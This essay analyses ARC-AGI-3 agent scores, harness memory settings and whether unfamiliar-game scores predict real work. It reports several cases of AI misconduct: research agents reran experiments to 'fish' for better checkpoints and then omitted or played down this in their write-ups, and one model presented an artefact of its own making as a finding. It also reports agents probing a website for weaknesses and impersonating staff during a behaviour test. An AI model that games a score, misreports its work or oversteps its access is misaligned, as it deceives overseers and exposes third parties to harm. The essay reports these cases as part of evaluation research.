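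The March figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Faisal gives the Standard scores for the last three models, from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness. It is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, since the page lists Provider Adapter scores for the other three autumn models.

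The same page offers some support for the weak form of the proposal, that tests of exploration reveal something other tests miss. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles supply all the evidence at the start. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Inkling scored 2.6% and Claude scored 72.4%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, if Claude had the Provider Adapter and Inkling did not, but the models' nearly equal puzzle scores did not predict their scores in the games.

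### How the models failed in the spring

Even at launch, some agents did much better with extra software. Symbolica AI's Arcgentica used a top-level agent that left all play to subagents. They returned short summaries, so the top-level agent could keep track of a plan without filling its context. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Arcgentica solved all three games the foundation had released early. With Claude Opus 4.6, it later scored 36.1% on the 25 public games, according to a table by Banwait.

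To find out why models did so badly without such help, ARC Prize examined 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 played the public games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to recreate a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

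In other runs, the models mistook a game for one they already knew. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, the maze with a switch that changes an icon, was the bat-and-ball game Breakout. The models also misidentified games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others, and then spent their actions testing the rules of those games.

In the third pattern, the model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false premise that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. Finishing an early level is therefore weak evidence of learning, which is a good reason for the benchmark to give early levels little weight.

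In most of these failures, the models had found the evidence they needed but did not work out what it meant. In cd82, Opus had the two observations it needed within six steps but lacked a rule that connected them. The two models failed in nearly opposite ways, which their very low scores do not show. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 had more ideas, some of them right, but did not commit to any. In ar25, a game about reflections, it correctly identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as explanations.

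GPT-5.5 does not normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it asked the model for fuller explanations. The model's reasoning in the scored runs may have been different. GPT-5.5 may also have kept starting over with new theories because it lost its reasoning after each move, which would have little to do with its judgement.

### What the official harness discarded

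OpenAI found this problem in July when it investigated its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 frames. A level can easily take longer than that, and by then the harness would have dropped the experiments in which the player learned the controls.

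OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one action to the next and old messages were condensed instead of deleted, using compaction, as Codex does. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the harness. But OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, not how much each contributed. The official harness removes the model's earlier reasoning, which takes away information. This may also have hurt the model because OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view, so they have had little practice without it.

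ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised set-up, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, the models were not tested under equal conditions, even though the set-up was nominally the same.

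That headline's claim is hard to assess in any case, because the two models' scores are for different sets of games and are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, while OpenAI's 38.3% was for the public ones. Even in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's July score to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so memory was not the only thing that changed that month. The model translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five environments that no model had solved before.

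### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

The September tests of GPT-6 Astra show the effect of memory most clearly, because ARC Prize ran the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. All scores from these tests are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
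| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly changed it in the Provider Adapter. One likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at each move, and more thinking lets it do so more reliably. A model that keeps its reasoning needs to work the game out only once. Token use also fits this explanation. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text in which models read and write.

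The top row is odd because the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even though it may have had no private reasoning to preserve at that setting. If so, the gain presumably came from the condensed history. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it did its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but that is only a guess.

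At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It therefore needed fewer actions than most of the people who completed those levels, but the action count can't show whether it explored better or just planned shorter routes.

### What successful agents do

Astra kept notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded which screen position controlled what, or the player's position, direction and load at a given turn. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. In the Standard harness such notes have to replace memory, so a model has a clear advantage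 if it writes down the rule rather than how it found it.

Several agents also treat their moves as experiments. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent submits each batch of actions with a written prediction of what will happen. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, so they remain available when the context fills up. The list of rejected hypotheses keeps the agent from repeating a mistake.

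Agents that can run code often write a program that simulates the game. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets an agent search its full history with code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs are not a fair comparison with people.

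*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness around this method and tests which parts of it matter. The model writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next screen. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports each wrong prediction, which the model uses to revise the program. The model can then use the program to search, without using moves in the real game, for a series of actions that wins the level or reaches a situation where it can test a rule it is unsure of. The harness carries out the resulting plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

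For example, a program for the third level of ls20 predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue when the player touched a certain object. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan and returned the result to the model, which had discovered a new rule.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, and 99.2% in Schema, where it completed every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. Claude Code already lets a model keep notes and run programs, so the extra 40 points came from something other than having a memory. To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts.

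| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Ignoring surprises hurt performance the most. On the second level of ls20, the version that did not stop after a wrong prediction assumed the player could use each refuelling station repeatedly. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

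The replay prevented a different mistake. In ar25, a revision to the program improved its predictions for the current level but cut its agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the replay, the model had no warning that the revision made the program less accurate overall. Writing the rules as a program also saved actions on the fifth level of cn04, where the player joins pieces by their connectors. The agent with prose notes kept revisiting the connection rules and took 1,219 actions, while the one with a program took 279.

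*VISTA* (2026) presents a harness that stores every past frame as a picture, rather than preserving what the agent has seen in programs, and lets the agent look back at any part of it. By September, the strongest model, Astra, came within a few points of a perfect score without such special methods, using only its developer's standard memory features.

### High scores on public games

Many of the highest scores of the summer were on public games, which anyone could study while building a harness. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Banwait's table lists the 100% as a score on the public set. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents another agent that writes programs, acknowledges that only the private games can show whether the agent's tools are general or have, unnoticed,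 been fitted to the public games.

Entries in the ARC Prize competition play hidden games on a single graphics processor, with no internet access and nine hours for the whole set. The first interim prize, for work up to the end of June, went to "The Duck", by the company Tufa Labs, which scored 1.21%. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% by the end of the competition and won, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

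Banwait's own agent shows how far public and hidden results can differ. It averaged between 59% and 64% on the public games in single runs, but scored 16.53% on the hidden ones. The two figures use somewhat different formulas, which accounts for some of the drop, but no plausible difference in formula would make the public score a good guide to the hidden one.

Frieder used the same open model as Banwait, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same type of processor and with the same nine-hour limit. The entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, where the scores are published but the games are not. Much of Frieder's work went into making the model smaller and faster, so that several copies of the agent could play at once. Competition scores therefore depend partly on how many useful steps an entry can complete in the time allowed. Frieder concludes that there was "no silver bullet",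 only many design choices that helped one another.

### Seeing the game

Banwait blames the models' failures on perception more than on planning, partly because of his trials with numbers and pictures on ls20. His agent therefore begins with ordinary code that finds objects, tracks them between frames and works out which places the player can reach. The code labels these findings as facts and ideas about an object's purpose as guesses, each with a one-action test.

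This briefing described the games much better than a plain list of cells did, scoring 25 of 28 points against 3 on an answer key that Banwait had written beforehand. On 23 games that he had not used in designing the code, the briefing's geometry was always right, but its guesses about objects' purposes were right only between 6% and 50% of the time.

Those guesses are a problem for the argument. A player can't tell from a still picture that a square is a switch and has to explore by pressing it to find out. Banwait attributes 72% of the score that his agent failed to earn to "perceptual misinduction", but he uses this term for any wrong belief about what an object is or does. By that definition, Opus 4.7's belief that a click teleported its character would also be an error of perception.

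His results in whole games are less impressive than the 25 points suggest. Over the public set, the agent averaged 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. With one run of each, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol received its frames as text both before and after OpenAI changed the settings, so clearer vision does not explain why it improved by 25 points once it could remember. Poor perception may still hold back some models, particularly smaller ones.

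### Ability, memory or practice

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness. The dates support this to some extent. In July, when the best official score for any of the models they used was 7.8%, they had already reported scores of about 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Those models therefore did not need new weights to learn the games.

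The July results only partly support the claim that the models could explore all along. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games. It reached 62.3% in Codex, where it could also keep files and run code, and 96.7% in Schema. The last 34 points came from software that made the model check its theory against every past move and stop when a prediction failed. Testing a theory against the evidence is a large part of learning, and Schema's designers had decided that the model should do it. The model still had to think of the rules and choose what to try. It could carry out the parts of an investigation, but it did not reliably follow the method on its own.

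Models have also improved without such help. In the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% in early July to 81.2% in November. The harness may have become more favorable to models in that time, because ARC Prize now describes notes that last for a whole game, whereas OpenAI described a record that lost its oldest entries. Such a change could explain some of the rise, but not why Claude Fable 5.2 scores 31 points more than Gemini 4 Argon under the same conditions.

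Another view is that memory is part of the ability being tested. An agent that finds a rule and then forgets it has not learned much, and deciding what to write down takes judgement. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The handling of memory also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when models must rely on their own notes, but trails it by two points when they keep their reasoning.

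The Standard harness is unfair in one respect as a comparison with people, though, because it erases the model's thoughts after each move and the human testers could remember theirs. The Provider Adapter is closer to the testers' situation, even if it may preserve more detail than most people remember. Its score is also a better measure of how well a system gathers information, because a low Standard score can mean either that the model explored badly or that it explored well and took poor notes. An employer whose agent must work for weeks across many separate sessions might reasonably care more about how well it takes notes.

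A less flattering explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games. Companies advertise their scores, which gave them a motive, and the timing is compatible with this explanation. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release had reached no more than 30% in the official harness. GPT-6 Astra, released more than five months after the benchmark, doubled that, but general progress would have produced the same pattern.

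High scores on semi-private games make it unlikely that models memorised the solutions, but the models could still have practised on thousands of imitations. Astra scores 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other with identical weights, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The model might still need both the practice and the memory to reach 99.9%. Practice could also partly explain Astra's low action counts.

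New games of a different kind provide better evidence. DiG-bench, a benchmark from August 2026, presents games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, with hidden rules and a small number of lives. In one game, the player tests strings to discover a rule, then classifies new ones, losing a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In the basic harness, it won 19 at maximum reasoning effort and 11 at medium effort. Practice on coloured grids would do little to prepare a model for these games, and the benchmark appeared only weeks before the model. Astra's skill therefore extends beyond games that look like ARC-AGI-3.

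Astra's performance seems less reliable outside ARC-AGI-3. At medium effort, it scored 98.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but won only about half of the DiG-bench games without a special harness. DiG-bench may be harder, and its basic harness may offer less memory. Schema raised the medium-effort DiG-bench result from 11 wins to 19 and cut lives lost from 96 to 34, which suggests that the model had been answering before testing its ideas properly at this setting.

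*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses what human players said aloud during ARC-AGI-3 games, and reports that both people and language models sometimes infer how a mechanism works before they have triggered it, by analogy with something familiar. The paper proposes games whose mechanisms contradict such expectations. A game might, for instance, let the player walk through walls but not across open floor. A system that depended on practice with ordinary games should lose much of its advantage there, while one that learns from its own tests should need only a few more actions. Many of the current mechanisms also cause a visible change right beside the player, so designers could make the evidence harder to find.

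ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models when they have their full memory, because several score above 97%. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will focus on tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

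## Scores in unfamiliar games compared with real work

An agent's score in unfamiliar games is useful to an employer mainly if it helps predict job performance better than scores on familiar tasks do alone. In July 2026, one leading model did much worse in the games than its other achievements suggested. By autumn, the leading models did much better in the games than at ordinary office work.

### A proof, a Pokémon game and 7.8%

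By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. It had also finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing video game, using only images of the screen. Its score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI and prompted the investigation of the harness.

The contrast is less surprising than it looks because proving a theorem is very different from learning a strange game. The statement of the conjecture contains everything needed to settle it, so a model can prove it without acting on any environment. Pokémon FireRed takes many hours of action, but the game came out in 2004, and the model had probably seen complete guides by players in its training data.

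Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards as they play, is a better test of whether Sol could cope with something new. The game came out after Sol's training data ended, so Sol can't have memorised it. But Sol probably knew a lot about the original Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and the cards have their effects printed on them. Sol beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges while working in Codex, but a single win doesn't show how often it would win.

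Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has since measured win rates for later models in both games. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the original at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% in the original and 35% in the sequel, compared with an estimated 85% and 95% for top human players. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that depended mainly on remembered strategies for the original should have done badly in the sequel. More general knowledge of this type of game could still have helped.

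Part of the contrast comes from the memory that Sol lost in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, and another part may come from poor planning rather than poor exploration. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July newsletter commentary by Alberto, relays ARC Prize's finding that Sol almost always worked out a game's main mechanics but failed later, when it had to combine them into a long plan. In the game lp85, for instance, it discovered that it had to move a piece out of the way until it was needed. If that finding is right, the 7.8% score greatly understated how well Sol explored and is poor evidence that exploring and proving theorems are separate abilities.

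### Office work at Epoch AI

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Those two also had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

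An earlier round in October, with older models, gives a better idea of how such failures happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. The idea goes back to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which proposed giving AI the tasks that people do at work and repeating the test as models improve.

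Hong and colleagues graded each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65%, but a manager would have rejected every one of their results or sent it back for revision. Models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at open-ended work that required judgement.

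The verdict is somewhat harsher because of how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for current models.

It is hard to tell from these tests whether the models would have looked for missing information. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. But it had one attempt and no human help, so it couldn't ask a colleague what a chart was for, as a new employee might.

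Two of the failures were of different kinds. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. It had the evidence but failed to learn from it, or perhaps to apply what it had learned. GPT-6 Astra's failure was closer to poor exploration. In a pilot experiment, it set such a low limit on the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. Repeating a few of those runs with a higher limit would have shown whether the limit was the cause.

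This is much the same mistake as looking only for number sequences that fit one's first guess. Astra made it despite scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its full memory, so a nearly perfect score in unfamiliar games does not guarantee good experiments elsewhere. Tests that supply all the necessary information would have been just as misleading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so its disappointing office work doesn't show that either kind of score predicts real work better.

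In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reached a similar view of the newer Claude model after using it before its release. He found it close to expert level in much of what he tried but well behind people in some important areas. He added that the gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

### Experiments that test nothing

InnovationEval, which has agents do machine-learning research from start to finish, gives the clearest view of agents investigating something for themselves. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen. Its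 method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for slower training and excluded the parts that broke the task's rules. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents ran many experiments, but some were useless as evidence. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Repeating a noisy measurement is good practice if the experimenter averages the results. Suppose a useless method has a true score of 50, and chance typically moves each run by about two points. The average of ten runs will be close to 50, but the best will usually be about 53. Someone who only counted experiments might have thought the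 agents were investigating thoroughly.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think the agents were probably gaming the score, though they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

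In research, an agent often has to judge its own success, and it can write a favourable report without having learned anything. ARC-AGI-3 scores would be a poor guide to whether an agent will do this, because the game determines whether a player has won a level. An agent that can run informative experiments may have little reason to do so if its aim is to look successful.

Some of Owen and Bye's results came from models that already had the answer, which is like giving an agent the manual for the button machine. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had more recent training data and showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. In another run, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and also failed to match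 the original. The agents therefore had trouble finding the idea and also carrying out the research, which no measure of exploration alone would predict.

### Whether agents ask and check

Other tests of long tasks give less detail about what agents do as they work. Agents' Last Exam contains professional tasks that take from hours to weeks. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that agents often declared a task finished without checking their work. They overlooked files, miscounted items or broke explicit instructions. Many of these mistakes are failures to gather easily available information, since an agent can find out whether a file is missing by looking. The best agent passed 25.2% of the tasks in the version of the benchmark that uses only typed commands, compared with 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, an older test of typed-command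 tasks.

A low success rate isn't always evidence of this problem. The Remote Labor Index uses paid projects from freelance platforms, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that by mid-2026 the best agents completed fewer than 5% of them to a professional standard. But Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* explains that reviewers had made sure each project's instructions and materials were complete. An agent with a complete brief has little reason to ask questions, so its failure is more likely to reflect the quality of its work. APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Epoch AI describes, gives agents many irrelevant files along with the ones they need. This requires some searching, but a grade for the final answer doesn't measure how well the agent searched.

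Simulated workdays are closer to an ordinary job because responsibilities change during the day. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of nine-hour days in a test of 18 models, while 13 of the others each completed fewer than 20%. Completion rates can't show whether Fable asked better questions or was better at the work itself.

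Agents on the internet sometimes explore, including in places they shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents in October in which agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside company's test of how AI systems behave. The agents accessed no private data. This was information seeking in a real environment, so a measure that simply rewarded more of it would have given the agents a higher score.

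### What would show predictive validity

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast some later outcome that matters. For a test that measures agency by exploration, the obvious outcome is success at new work. Researchers could record each model's scores in unfamiliar games and on familiar tasks, then give the models work designed after they were trained. They would use some of the models to fit a separate forecast from each score, then test both forecasts on the rest. If the forecasts based on game scores had smaller errors across many models, the game scores would have better predictive validity.

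The weak form of the proposal requires only that game scores improve a forecast that already uses familiar-task scores. That can still be hard when the two scores rise together. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with success at work, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Either score alone then accounts for 64% of the variation in success, and both together account for about 67%. A researcher who reported only the correlation of 0.8 would make the games look far more useful than they were.

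The studies of real work described above measure how well agents perform, but none tests which earlier score would have best predicted that performance. They therefore don't establish that game scores predict performance in real work. The correlation that Grams and colleagues found between a knowledge test and exploration doesn't establish this either, because they measured exploration in another game.

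A few striking cases can't show whether game scores track success at work, because people usually notice such cases only because they are striking. Small samples also give very imprecise estimates. If six models showed a correlation of 0.8 between game scores and success at work, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98. With 30 models, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, and successive versions from one company have a lot in common.

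The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra illustrates what is missing. The table combines their ARC-AGI-3 scores with OpenAI's results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and Lee's results from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
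| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

The scales differ, and ARC-AGI-3's squared penalty pushes low scores lower, so the larger jump in the games does not by itself mean a larger gain in ability. Researchers would need both models' results on the same new work to tell which score was the better guide to ability. InnovationEval tested both models, but Astra had apparently memorised the answer.

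The choice of familiar-task score matters too. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering, yet the two were roughly tied in Epoch's October work tests. A researcher who chose the comparison score after seeing the results could easily choose a weak one. Newer models also tend to do better at everything, so game scores would be more convincing evidence if they distinguished between models from the same few months, but ARC-AGI-3 no longer does this well for the strongest models with full memory.

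The work must also give agents something to learn. Epoch's October tests allowed only one attempt, so a fast learner had little chance to benefit from its mistakes. A month of related assignments for the same employer would be a fairer test, since discoveries in the first week could save time in the fourth. Epoch has begun to study this kind of learning with EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The July results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

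Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that if later models do learn this way, tests before release can't set an upper limit on what they will be able to do. A measure of learning could then be valuable even if it didn't help predict how well an agent performs when it first starts a job.
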